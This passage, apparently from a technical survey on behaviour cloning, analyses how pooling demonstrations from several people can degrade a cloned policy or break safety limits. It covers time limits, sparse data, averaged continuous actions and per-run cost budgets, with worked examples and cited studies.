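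The same authors have an example in which the imitator loses points outright. There are $N$ doors. The first opens only with a long code and always gives a reward of 1. One of the others, chosen afresh for each run, gives 2, and the rest give −2. The teacher knows which door is the good one and always earns 2. The student sees the teacher open each of those $N-1$ doors equally often and learns to pick one at random, so its expected return is

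$$\frac{2 - 2(N-2)}{N-1} = -\frac{2(N-3)}{N-1}.$$

With four doors, this is about −0.67. In the experiment, the expected best score for pure imitation from ten random choices of training settings was −0.59. A student that ignored the teacher and learned the code would earn 1.

In a further experiment, Weihs and colleagues varied how much farther the teacher could see than the student. The goal was in a random corner of a square grid, and both teacher and student could see only a limited distance. The researchers trained 25 students for each pair of distances and tested each student on 200 runs. Students who saw as far as their teacher came close to the best possible time for that distance. Students whose teacher saw even slightly farther had much longer runs. But the largest differences did not always give the worst results, which the researchers attribute to the changing mix of states during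 training.

These are all toy tasks, and several were designed to show the problem, so we can't use them to estimate how much a hospital clone would lose. They do show that a better-informed demonstrator can be worse to copy, and that no amount of extra data from the same log helps.

### Time limits

Logged and simulated runs often stop at a time limit. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a widely used software interface for simulated tasks, distinguishes termination, when the run reaches a state that ends it, from truncation, when time runs out. The occupancy theorem covers only runs that terminate. After a truncation, the log records the last state reached but not what the demonstrator did there, so the visits no longer balance.

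We can calculate the effect. Suppose the log stops every run after $H$ steps. Let $\bar d_H(s)$ be the average number of recorded visits to state $s$ per run, and let $c(s)$ be the chance that the limit stops a run just as it arrives in $s$. Let $P(s' \mid s)$ be the clone's probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. Each recorded visit to $s'$ is a start or an arrival, but an arrival at the moment of the cut-off leaves no record:

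$$\bar d_H(s') = p_0(s') - c(s') + \sum_s \bar d_H(s)\, P(s' \mid s).$$

This is the flow equation from the proof of the theorem, with $p_0 - c$ in place of the starting probabilities. Now let $h(s)$ be the clone's expected number of steps from $s$ to a proper end, with no time limit. Every start in $s$ leads to $h(s)$ recorded steps on average, so adding up the visits to all states gives

$$\sum_s \bar d_H(s) = \sum_s p_0(s)\, h(s) - \sum_s c(s)\, h(s).$$

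The left side is the demonstrators' average recorded time. The first sum on the right is the clone's expected time. Rearranged:

$$\text{clone's time} = \text{recorded time} + \sum_s c(s)\, h(s).$$

The clone therefore takes longer than the time recorded in the log, and the difference is the time it would need to finish the runs that the demonstrators left unfinished. If the limit never stops a run, $c(s)$ is zero everywhere and the two times are equal, consistent with the theorem. The formula assumes that the clone always finishes eventually.

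Suppose a task has two cells, A and B, and 5% of runs start in each. One person freezes in A but leaves B in one step, and the other does the reverse. The other 90% of runs avoid both cells and take 2 steps. With a limit of 100 steps, each person averages $0.05 \times 100 + 0.05 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 6.85$ steps.

The clone learns from equal numbers of runs by each person. For every run in which someone leaves cell A after one step, the log has another run with 100 records of someone staying there. The clone therefore leaves A with probability 1/101 per step, and the same is true of cell B.

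| Start | Each person, limit of 100 | Clone, limit of 100 | Clone, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A or B (10% of runs) | 50.5 | 63.7 | 101 |
| Elsewhere (90% of runs) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 6.85 | 8.17 | 11.9 |

The formula gives the same result for the clone without a limit. The limit stops 2.5% of the recorded runs in cell A and another 2.5% in cell B. From either cell the clone needs 101 more steps on average, so its average run takes $6.85 + 0.05 \times 101 = 11.9$ steps.

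The clone scores worse than both people under the same 100-step limit. A longer limit would not help, because the people who freeze would then add even more records of staying put. For any long limit, the clone's average time under that limit stays about 26% above the people's in the two awkward cells.

The clone may not really be worse, because without a step limit each person would stay frozen forever in 5% of runs, while the clone would always get out eventually. The limit hides most of the damage that freezing does to the two people's averages. It also makes the step number part of the state, since a walker with one step left has different prospects from one with a hundred. If the clone's input includes the step number, the theorem applies again, and the clone averages 6.85 steps with the limit in place.

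Deleting the unfinished runs from the log would have an even larger effect in this example, because the only remaining records from cell A would come from the person who leaves it. The clone would then average 1.9 steps.

Reinforcement learning has a remedy for truncation that resembles the formula. When time runs out, the algorithm adds an estimate of the future reward from the last state. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applies this to simulated walking robots that train on stretches of 300 steps and then have to keep going for up to a million. Ordinary cloning doesn't make this correction, because it only counts the actions in the log.

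### Too few records

The theorem also assumes unlimited data, and real logs may have very few records from some states. Suppose fifty starting states each occur in 1% of runs. After 100 runs, each of them has a $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, chance of being missing from the log. About 18% of new runs therefore start in one of these fifty states when the clone has no data from it.

In states missing from the data, a clone's actions depend on how the model extrapolates, even if the clone copies only one person. Pooling can make this problem less severe by supplying more records, but it can also make fitting harder, because the model has to fit several people's habits at once and usually does not learn each state separately. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* considers behaviours that each apply in a different region of the state space. The amount of data from one region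 would have no effect on another in a table of exact counts, but when a model's parameters serve all regions, the behaviour with the most records can bias the rest.

*The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured how much pooling human demonstrations reduces performance. The data were recordings of two experienced and two inexperienced people operating a simulated robot arm by remote control. In the main task, the arm has to put a square nut on a rod. Guo and colleagues trained clones on 12 to 100 demonstrations from the experienced pair, the inexperienced pair, or both, and let them run for up to 200 seconds.

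| Training set of 100 demonstrations | Success within 100 seconds |
|---|---|
| Experienced pair only | 57% |
| Inexperienced pair only | 52% |
| Half from each pair | 47% |

The pooled clones did worse than the clones of either pair. They trailed the inexperienced pair's clones by 5 percentage points (95% interval 1 to 9, accounting only for randomness in training). Under the usual 25-second limit, however, the pooled clones rank between the other two overall. The inexperienced operators are slow, and so are their clones, which succeed in only 35% of runs within that time.

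Guo and colleagues also tested whether demonstrations keep their value when pooled. Under the 25-second limit, a clone needs 1.55 times as many demonstrations from the inexperienced pair as from the experienced pair to reach the same success rate. If every demonstration kept its value, a clone trained on a half-and-half set would need 1.22 times as many as one trained on the experienced pair alone. It needed 13% more than that, and the excess was 13% to 14% at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds. In a second task, which involved moving a can, the excess was 9%. With a different type of model, the result was too uncertain to show whether there was an excess.

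The slower operators' larger share of the training data seems to explain little of the excess. Their demonstrations are longer and supply 66% of the training sequences in a half-and-half set, but when Guo and colleagues gave every demonstration the same weight, the excess was 14%, compared with 15% in a matched run of the usual method.

The problem can also arise without a difference in skill. With 40 demonstrations in total, clones of a single experienced operator had about 1.8 times the odds of success of a clone trained on both experienced operators. The authors suggest this may be because people who work at different speeds respond to the same situation with different actions, which makes training less stable.

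The study does not isolate the lack of data as a cause, because the models also have a short memory and output continuous movements. It compares clones with each other, not with the operators themselves, and covers only four people. When Guo and colleagues added demonstrations from the inexperienced pair to an existing set from the experienced pair, success rose in all four cases they tested, so the study does not show that teams should throw data away. Pooling was worse than using the same number of demonstrations from one pair, but better than using half as many.

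### Experts trained to defeat cloning

The largest reported gap between demonstrators and their clone was created on purpose. In *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel wanted to stop outsiders from copying a policy by watching it. They trained several policies together to each do the task well while making a clone of their pooled demonstrations do it badly.

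They tested this with pairs of experts on a 10 × 10 grid, where reaching the goal in fewer steps earns a better score. For comparison, they also trained near-optimal pairs with no incentive to defeat a clone.

| Pair of experts | Experts' score | Clone's score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to defeat cloning | −16.24 | −44.27 |
| Ordinary, near-optimal | −16.74 | −16.67 |

The ordinary pairs behave as the occupancy theorem predicts, with the experts and the clone differing by only 0.07. The specially trained experts score slightly better than the ordinary ones, but their clone takes about 28 more steps than they do.

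Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel describe such experts as impossible to clone. The theorem rules this out for expected return, however the experts are trained, if the states are exact, the runs are complete and the data is unlimited. So one of the conditions must fail here. The weights are probably not the problem, because they depend on the state in the paper's formula for the clone.

A time limit is a plausible cause, though the authors do not suggest it. They mention squares where an expert stays put, and they clip times at 100 steps, as in the example with cells A and B. With clipping, an expert that never leaves a certain square loses only 100 points when it gets stuck there. The other expert can compensate by leaving that square quickly, but the clone learns mostly to stay.

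At most about 16% of the experts' runs can have reached the limit, since otherwise their average would be above 16.24 steps. By a rough estimate from the cut-off formula, the clone would need more than 170 further steps on average from the states where the limit stopped a run to account for a gap of 28 steps. One awkward cell in the earlier example adds about 100 steps, so the clone would have to get stuck more than once per run, or in cells where one expert gets stuck more often than the other passes through. Both can happen on a grid with 100 cells, but we cannot tell from the scores alone whether they did.

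In a preliminary test, giving the observer a memory of earlier steps largely closed the gap. This also fits, because a memory of staying put is a clue to which expert the observer is following.

Piazza and Behzadan (2021), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Policy Imitation via Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP)*, have the same aim but use a single policy instead of a group. With probability $\delta$ their policy takes its best action. Otherwise it picks at random among actions whose estimated value is within a margin $\rho$ of the best, so that each random choice loses little value. They tested the method on three simple games, against imitators that combine demonstrations with their own trial and error. These imitators generally scored lower than those trained on undisturbed demonstrations, but mainly early in training.

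This method cannot produce a clone that is worse than its demonstrator once there is enough data. The randomised policy depends only on the current state, so an exact clone of it is the same policy and earns the same return. The randomness only increases the number of observations needed to copy the best actions. Piazza and Behzadan calculate that an observer who could return to a state and watch again would need $1/\delta$ attempts on average to see the best action there, or two attempts if the policy takes its best action half the time.

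## What goes wrong when a model averages the actions themselves?

Every pooled policy discussed so far picks an action that some demonstrator would take. When actions are numbers, such as steering angles or doses, many models instead output a single number for each state, close to the average of the recorded actions, and that number can be a bad action even if the recorded ones were all good.

### Why squared error leads to the mean

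Suppose a model has to output one number $c$ in a given state, and training penalises the squared distance between $c$ and each recorded action $a$. If the recorded actions have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a - c)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + (\mu - c)^2.$$

The model has no influence on the first term, so it does best with $c = \mu$. On pooled logs, this is the mean action of the visit-weighted average:

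$$\mu(s) = \sum_a a\, \pi_{\text{visit}}(a \mid s).$$

The regression model therefore weights the demonstrators exactly as the pooled clone does, but it averages their actions, whereas the clone samples one.

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle. Half of the drivers steer −1 and pass on the left, half steer +1 and pass on the right, and any value between −0.5 and 0.5 leads to a crash. The regression model outputs the mean, 0, so it hits the obstacle on every run, although no driver ever did. More generally, if a share $w$ of the drivers goes right, the mean is $2w - 1$, and the car crashes whenever $w$ is between 25% and 75%.

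A model can also output a bell curve (a normal distribution) and draw its action from it. The best-fitting curve has the mean and standard deviation of the data, here 0 and 1. About 38% of its draws fall between −0.5 and 0.5, where nobody steered, and another 13% fall beyond ±1.5, a sharper turn than anyone made. If a crash subtracts 10 points and nothing else affects the score, the drivers and the pooled clone score 0, the bell curve averages about −3.8, and the regression model scores −10.

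If training penalises the absolute distance instead of its square, the model learns the median action. If 60% of the drivers go right, the median is +1 and the car is safe. But with an exact tie, every value from −1 to +1 has the same average penalty, so the outcome depends on the details of training.

The occupancy theorem covers only policies that take each action as often as it appears in the logs, so it does not apply to a model that outputs the mean action. In the three-cell corridor, if a step left is coded as −1 and a step right as +1, half of the records from cell 2 are −1 and half are +1. The regression model therefore outputs 0 there and never moves again, whereas the two people and the visit-weighted average policy all eventually get out.

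Mean actions can also lead to states that appear in nobody's data, whereas the exact visit-weighted average never leads to such states. In the driving example, the regression model soon has the car close to the obstacle and heading straight at it. No driver was ever in that position, so the log contains no examples of how to recover.

Averaging is harmless when every action between the recorded ones is also acceptable. If one doctor gives 10 units of a drug and another gives 12, 11 is probably fine. But if one gives a full dose of drug A and the other a full dose of drug B, the mean is half a dose of each, which may be too little of either.

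### Tests with known alternatives

In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) built four navigation tasks in which they knew every valid route. One task has 2 routes around obstacles, another has 4, and the other two have 16 each. Each model trained on 1,000 demonstrations per task. It saw one picture of the starting position and had to output the whole path at once, without correcting it along the way.

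The regression model scored zero on all four tasks. Its paths ran between the valid routes. (It may have been trained on absolute rather than squared error, since the paper gives absolute error as the default for several of its models. The routes were equally common, so the median offers little protection here.)

The other seven models were generative policies, which turn random numbers into actions and can therefore act differently in the same state. On the two easier tasks, six of the seven succeeded in at least 88% of runs. On the tasks with 16 routes, all seven found nearly every route but succeeded in only 34% to 52% of runs. So a model can find all the routes and still produce many invalid paths between them.

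In the steering example, suppose a generative policy draws $u$ from a standard bell curve and steers by $m$ times $u$, cut off at −1 and +1. As $u$ rises, the steering passes through the forbidden middle. With $m = 1$ it lands there in 38% of runs, no better than the fitted bell curve. With $m = 10$ this falls to 4%. A policy that changes smoothly with its random input has to be very steep between the alternatives, or it will often land between them.

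Datres and colleagues proved a general version of this trade-off and looked for it in their trained models. They took pairs of random inputs that led to different routes and moved from one to the other in small steps. Almost none of the inputs in between gave an invalid path on the easier tasks, but about half did on the 16-route tasks, where the models were also less steep.

They then tried a real surgical robot on an artificial abdomen. It had to grasp a piece of bowel without touching a marked sensitive area, which had a safe place to grasp on either side. The training data had 45 demonstrations for each side, and each model got 20 attempts.

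| Model | Sides used | Successes | Grasps in the forbidden area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | neither | 0 of 20 | 20 |
| Flow model (generative) | both, equally often | 19 of 20 | 1 |
| Generative model that had collapsed to one side | one | 17 of 20 | 2 |
| Another generative model | both, almost equally often | 13 of 20 | 3 |

The regression model entered the forbidden area every time. The collapsed model used only one of the two demonstrated ways but still succeeded in 85% of its attempts, a higher rate than one of the models that used both. With 20 attempts each, small differences between the generative models mean little, but the regression model's failure is clear. On this task, dropping one of the two ways reduced success far less than blending them did.

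### Do ordinary robot logs contain distinct alternatives?

Datres and colleagues designed tasks that can be done in several valid ways, which researchers call modes. Researchers disagree about whether the logs people normally train on have several modes. For some years, the usual explanation for why generative policies succeeded in robotics was that, unlike regression, they can represent several modes.

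*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) tested this explanation on 28 benchmarks, giving regression and flow models the same network architectures, which earlier comparisons had often not done. Regression came within 5% of the flow models on most tasks and fell clearly behind only on a few that need high precision, such as hanging up a tool. There was no substantial gap on Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place and can go around it on either side. Researchers had long used Push-T as an example of a task with two modes.

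In another test, Pan and colleagues sampled 64 actions from a trained flow model in each state and executed their mean. If the model had learned distinct alternatives, averaging them should have ruined its performance.

| Task | Success with one sampled action | Success with the mean of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Kitchen | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Tool-Hang | 0.80 | 0.76 |

They also looked at the sampled actions in states chosen for their ambiguity, such as a position on the T's axis of symmetry, and found a single cluster in each state.

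To remove any remaining alternatives from the data, Pan and colleagues next recorded new Tool-Hang demonstrations from a trained policy that always acts the same way in the same state. The flow model still beat regression, by 0.72 to 0.64. They conclude that modes cannot explain the whole advantage, and this seems right. But the flow model's lead fell to 8 points, from 20 on the original human data (0.78 to 0.58). Part of the larger lead may have come from variation in how people acted, or the new demonstrator may have been easier to copy.

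The paper's explanation is that generative policies refine an action in several steps and train with added noise. Its two-step regression model with just these features roughly matched the flow models, even though it does not try to learn the full range of recorded actions. This does not show that mean actions are harmless, because the second step can undo the averaging.

Suppose 60% of drivers steer +1 and 40% steer −1. The first step outputs the mean, 0.2. The second step has learned to recover a recorded action from a slightly shrunken and noisy copy of it. It receives 0.18, which is much more likely to be a copy of +1 than of −1, so an ideal model outputs almost exactly +1. Only an exact tie would leave it at 0. (A real model would rarely have seen an input like 0.18 in training, so its output is less certain.)

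Datres and colleagues agree with Pan and colleagues about the standard benchmarks. They estimated the number of modes per state by comparing what different demonstrations did next from similar states. On the navigation tasks, their method recovered the true numbers almost exactly. On five standard simulated benchmarks, the estimates were between 1.0 and 1.2, and regression was generally competitive. In a task where a robot pushes two blocks to their targets in either order, regression reached 1.99 of 2 goals, the best score of any model, and used both orders about equally often. It could use both because the blocks' starting positions varied between runs, and those positions determined the order.

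The regression model can crash on every run even when the average number of modes per state is close to one. This can happen if the drivers disagree at the first of ten steps and agree at the other nine, which gives an average of 1.1. The number of modes can also change with the state. In an example from *Composite Gaussian Processes Flows for Learning Discontinuous Multimodal Policies* (Wang, Sasaki and Matsubara, 2025), a robot can grasp a chair in four places at one angle but in only one place after the chair has turned.

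However, a model that chooses new actions every few steps may not stay in the middle. If the car drifts slightly left early on, most of the nearby records come from drivers who were already going left, so the mean there also leans left. Datres and colleagues suggest that small deviations like this can put a policy on one of the demonstrated routes, but their navigation models could not choose again partway through.

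### Does the finding carry over to logs from many people?

Pan and colleagues do not report how many people recorded each benchmark, and Datres and colleagues list only the number of demonstrations. The closest evidence comes from Robomimic, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks with two kinds of human data. One comes from proficient operators only, and the other from a mix of proficient and less proficient operators, presumably several people. The table shows the best success rates that Pan and colleagues report for two of the harder tasks.

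| Task and input | Operators | Flow | Regression | Two-step regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, exact positions | proficient | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Square, exact positions | mixed | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Square, camera images | proficient | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Square, camera images | mixed | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transport, exact positions | proficient | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Transport, exact positions | mixed | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
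| Transport, camera images | proficient | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Transport, camera images | mixed | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Mixed data lower nearly every score, but they do not consistently hurt regression more than the flow model. On Square with images, the flow model's lead over regression grows from nothing with proficient operators to 14 points with mixed ones. On Transport with exact positions, it grows only from 20 points to 24. In the other two comparisons, regression does at least as well as the flow model with either kind of data. These comparisons cannot separate the effect of the number of operators from the effect of their skill, so they provide little evidence about equally skilled people who do a task in different ways.

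The amount of data per state probably matters as much as the number of people. Pan and colleagues attribute the missing modes to sparse data, because two demonstrations in a space with many dimensions rarely pass close enough to each other to conflict. In one version of Push-T, 24 numbers describe each state. Splitting each number into just "high" and "low" gives almost 17 million combinations, while the log that Datres and colleagues used has 206 demonstrations. With so little data per state, a regression model has little to average. It can follow one demonstration in some states and another in others, and switch sharply between them. In Pan and colleagues' illustration of dense data with two true modes, regression does end up in the middle. The two groups therefore agree on the mechanism, but it is unclear how often real data trigger it.

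Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, point out that an ordinary log usually holds only one action for each exact observation and omits the others the demonstrator might have taken. So if a trained policy has only one mode, that does not show that the demonstrators had only one way of acting.

One experiment used an artificial demonstrator that chooses evenly among four kinds of action. The initial training sets each had 1,000 records. With one action per observation, the generative model learned a single kind of action for each observation. With 100 actions for each of ten observations, it used all four kinds equally. When the training set grew to 100,000 records, one action per observation was enough for the model to learn all four kinds, because it could learn from neighbouring observations.

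A regression model that passes its tests on a small log could get worse as more people contribute. When records are sparse, the model can copy the nearest one, but when many conflicting records lie close together, the least-squares prediction is their mean. Chew Chia and colleagues did not test regression.

Medical records may reach that point sooner than robot logs, because a short summary often describes the patient. Suppose a model of the septic shock data used four measurements, each sorted into three bands. That makes 81 kinds of patient, so the 5,322 patients in the steroid study by Soni and colleagues would average about 66 per kind, treated by many different doctors. Starting a steroid is a yes-or-no choice, for which a model would normally output a probability, so it doesn't have to blend the two. A model that outputs a dose as a single number would have to blend the doses those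 doctors chose.

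## How can a pooled policy break a safety limit that every demonstrator kept?

A safety limit can apply to the average cost over many runs, to particular states and actions, or to the total cost of a single run. A pooled policy can keep one of these limits and break another. Unless noted otherwise, we assume the conditions of the occupancy theorem: exact states, unlimited data, complete runs, and the same starting states as in the logs.

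### Limits on average cost

Because the occupancy theorem also covers expected total cost, the visit-weighted average stays within an average budget $\kappa$ if every demonstrator does:

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{visit}}) = \sum_i w_i\, J_c(\pi_i) \le \kappa.$$

If there are several kinds of harm, each with its own limit, the visit-weighted average keeps every limit, because the same visits determine the total for each harm. The trajectory-level mixture produces the same average amount of each harm.

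The fixed-weight average has no such guarantee. If each step in the three-cell corridor counts as one unit and the safety limit is an average of 2 units, both walkers keep the limit but their fixed-weight average breaks it.

### Forbidden states and actions

Some limits are absolute, such as never stepping into a pit. We can write such a limit as a cost of one for each violation and a budget of zero. Because costs are never negative, their average over runs is zero only if every run has zero cost. Avoiding dangerous states is therefore a special case of both limits on the average and limits on every run, as McMahan and Zhu (2023) note in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

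The visit-weighted average therefore never does anything forbidden if no demonstrator does. The fixed-weight average can do something forbidden, as at the fork, and so can a model that outputs the mean action, as in the steering example.

A real clone keeps such limits only approximately. A typical neural network gives every action a nonzero probability, so the chance of taking a forbidden action at least once grows with the length of the run. If a forbidden action has a probability of 0.1% at each of 100 steps, the clone takes it at least once in 9.5% of runs. A programmer who knows which actions are forbidden can block them.

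### A budget for every run

Suppose a route has two stages, each with a safe road and a risky shortcut. Each shortcut adds one unit of risk, and the safety limit is one unit per run. One demonstrator takes the shortcut only at stage 1 and the other only at stage 2, so neither ever exceeds the limit.

Each person supplies half of the runs and passes through both stages in each one. The visit-weighted average therefore takes the shortcut with probability one half at each stage, as does the fixed-weight average.

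| Cost of the run | Each person | Trajectory-level mixture | Visit-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | never | 25% |
| 1 | always | always | 50% |
| 2 | never | never | 25% |
| Average cost | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The visit-weighted average exceeds the budget in a quarter of its runs, although its average cost is the same as each person's. If one person supplies a share $w$ of the runs, the fraction that exceeds the budget is $w(1-w)$, which is still 9% when $w = 0.9$.

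Longer routes make violations more common. Suppose there are ten stages and a budget of five, and each person takes five shortcuts, at the stages where the other takes none. The averaged policy then tosses ten coins, and by symmetry it exceeds five shortcuts with probability

$$\frac12\left(1 - \binom{10}{5}\frac{1}{2^{10}}\right) = \frac{386}{1024} \approx 37.7\%.$$

With 100 stages and a budget of 50, the rate is 46%, although the typical excess is then smaller relative to the budget.

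Adding more people does not help either. Suppose ten people each take one shortcut, each at a different stage, and the budget is one shortcut per run. The clone takes each shortcut with probability 1/10. It exceeds the budget in 26% of runs, and in 7% it takes three or more.

The average cost still limits how often a run can have a very high cost. By Markov's inequality, if runs cost $\mu$ on average, at most a share $\mu/x$ of them can cost $x$ or more. This bound is little help when demonstrators use their whole budget, as in the shortcut example. But if their average cost is 0.05 units and the budget is 1, the visit-weighted average policy can exceed the budget in at most 5% of runs.

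### Measuring the worst runs

A limit on single runs can cap the chance of exceeding the budget, or the average cost of the worst few per cent of runs (conditional value at risk), rather than forbid every overrun. In the ten-stage example, every run by each person costs 5 units, so their worst 10% also average 5. The clone's worst 10% average about 7.7. The mixture and the clone have the same occupancy but different worst runs, so occupancy alone cannot determine whether a policy keeps such a limit.

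The gap between the average run and the worst ones can be much larger than this. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) measured it for policies that steer simulated robots around hazards, with a safety limit of 25 units per run. One algorithm's policies averaged 19 units, within the limit, but their worst 10% of runs averaged 139. Across nine combinations of algorithm and task, the worst 10% averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit, though in eight of the nine the overall average also exceeded it. These policies learned by trial and error, so we can't infer from these figures how large the gap would be for a pooled clone.

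A guarantee of safety "with high probability" may also apply only to the average cost. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), every policy the algorithm tries has an expected cost within the limit, with high probability over the learning process, but a single run of such a policy can still exceed the limit.

### Adding the cost so far to the state

In the shortcut example, the clone's state includes the stage but not whether the clone has already taken a shortcut. Suppose the state also includes the cost so far. At stage 2, the records with a cost of 1 all come from the person who took the first shortcut and now takes the safe road, while those with a cost of 0 all come from the other person, who now takes the shortcut. The clone copies both, so its total cost is exactly 1 on every run.

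Including the cost so far in the state keeps the visit-weighted average policy within budget in general. No demonstrator ever visits an over-budget state, and the averaged policy reaches only states that some demonstrator visits.

The occupancy theorem preserves the expected number of visits to every state, including the final ones, and each final state now includes the total cost of the run. Since a run ends only once, the clone reaches each possible total as often as the trajectory-level mixture does. If one demonstrator exceeds the budget in 3% of runs and another in 1%, and they supply equal shares of the runs, the clone exceeds it in 2%.

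This works even if the clone switches between people. Suppose one of the two people on the ten-stage route takes the shortcuts at odd stages and the other at even stages. After every second stage both have the same total cost, so the clone again has an even chance of following either. It can produce 32 different runs, 30 of which neither person took, and every run has a total cost of exactly five.

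Researchers in safe reinforcement learning also add the remaining budget to the state, for policies that learn by trial and error. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) do this and replace the usual objective with a large penalty once the budget runs out. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) argues that, for limits on a count of damage, the remaining budget is the only information about the past that a policy needs.

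McMahan and Zhu prove that a policy that must never exceed its budget but can't see the cost so far can be arbitrarily far from the best one, even in a task with one state, two actions and two steps, because it has to hold back in case it has already used too much of the budget. They also prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, because it includes the problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. A clone does not have to find the best policy, since it only copies people who already stay within the budget.

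Including the budget in the state does not guarantee that a learner will use it well. Tetteh and Fleming tried four versions of this method on one of their navigation tasks. As the penalties became stricter, the policies stopped doing the task, and the worst 10% of runs still exceeded five times the budget. They suggest this may be because the hazards were in places the robot had to pass through. In their walking and running tasks, where safe runs with a high return were common, several other methods kept the worst runs within the budget.

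In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) learn from existing logs, including records of ship traffic in the Singapore Strait. Their method rules out any action whose expected future cost is bound to exceed the remaining budget. They point out that subtracting each cost from the budget works when outcomes are certain, but not when they are random. For example, an action with an expected cost of 1 might cost 2, which could leave the policy with no permitted action. They therefore track a different quantity in random environments.

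The main difficulty for a clone is having enough data. With a budget of 30 whole units, each original state splits into up to 31 states, each with fewer records. The harm must also be known before the next decision. If a drug damages the kidneys but nobody notices for a week, the state cannot include the damage when the doctor chooses the next dose.

A programmer can also leave the clone as it is and check each action before it happens. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a limit for each step based on the remaining budget and time. On the two-stage route, such a check would block the second shortcut whenever the clone had already taken the first. The clone would never exceed the budget, but it would average only 0.75 shortcuts per run instead of 1, which would make it slower than both people if shortcuts save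 time.

### Two drugs that are safe only separately

Harm can also come from a combination of actions. Suppose two drugs each help with an illness, but taking both on the same day damages the kidneys. One doctor gives drug A in the morning and nothing in the evening. The other gives nothing in the morning and drug B in the evening. Each treats half of the patients, and nobody is harmed.

Suppose the clone sees only the time of day and the patient's blood pressure, which is the same for both doctors' patients. It gives each drug with probability one half, so a quarter of its patients get both.

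On the two-stage route, pooling left the average cost unchanged, but here it raises the rate of kidney damage from zero to 25%. The harm of drug B depends on whether the patient has had drug A, which the state omits. This violates the theorem's condition on the states, so the theorem no longer protects average costs or rules out forbidden actions. If the state includes the drugs already given that day, the clone never gives both. Including the last treatment in the state, as Matsson and colleagues suggest, would be enough in this case.

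In practice, nobody may know what is missing from the state. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, train a network on stretches of behaviour labelled safe or unsafe. The network processes a run step by step and keeps a summary of what has happened, which the policy can also use. In their tests, a policy without this summary could not fully keep the limit. The method needs examples of unsafe behaviour, which logs from careful people may not contain. Low and Kumar took theirs from policies trained without a safety limit.

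### The weakness of trajectory-level mixtures

The trajectory-level mixture never switches demonstrators during a run, so it avoids the problems with shortcuts and drug combinations. But it can meet a limit on average cost even if one demonstrator is dangerous. Suppose nine out of ten demonstrators have a cost of 0 on every run and the tenth has a cost of 5. The mixture's average cost is 0.5, which is within a limit of 1, yet one run in ten has a cost of 5.

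Mixing state by state makes the worst runs less severe in this example. Suppose each run has five steps, everyone passes through all of them, and the tenth person incurs one unit at each. The visit-weighted average then incurs a unit with probability 1/10 at each step.

| | Trajectory-level mixture | Visit-weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Runs that cost more than 1 | 10% | 8.1% |
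| Runs that cost 5 | 10% | 0.001% |
| Average of the worst 10% of runs | 5 | 1.9 |

Switching between people removes the link between one person's choices at different steps. This is harmful when people offset a risk at one step with caution at another, as on the two-stage route, but it helps when one person takes all the risks.

The difference is greatest in tasks that never end. Suppose one operator always runs a machine fast, at a cost of 2 a day, and another always runs it slowly, at no cost. Under the trajectory-level mixture, half of the machines run fast forever, at a cost of 2 a day each. Under the state-wise averaged policy, a coin toss sets each machine's speed every day, so every machine's long-run average cost is 1 a day.

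In *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, Ross and Varadarajan (1989) study limits of this kind, which require each run's long-run average to stay below a given value with probability one. They show that in many tasks, the policies that keep such a limit differ from those that keep a limit on the expected average. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) add the total violation so far to the state in tasks without an end. With high probability, the total violation along the actual run of their algorithm grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of steps, so the violation per step shrinks towards zero.

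Choosing a policy at random at the start of a run is an established method in the theory of constrained decisions, as well as a way to model pooled logs. Chen, Dong and Wang (2021), in *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, call the result a mixing policy. They cite a theorem by Altman that such mixtures of memoryless policies can do as well as any other policy when the limits apply to average costs. Ono, El Chamie and colleagues (2016), in *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, show that with $K$ limits, a random choice among $K+1$ plans is enough to reach the lowest expected cost. They apply the method to several problems, including planning Mars landings.

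Suppose a fast route uses 2 units of a safety budget, a slow one uses none, and the budget allows an average of 1 unit per run. The best policy tosses a coin before each run and takes the fast route half of the time. The toss reveals, before the run starts, whether that run will use twice the average allowed.

Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) call a similar behaviour stochastic self-destruction in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. In their example, a rover must go through a cave by one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, which would cause 10 units of wheel damage. Tunnel B is clear. The rover's expected damage must not exceed 5 units, and its sensor is right 80% of the time.

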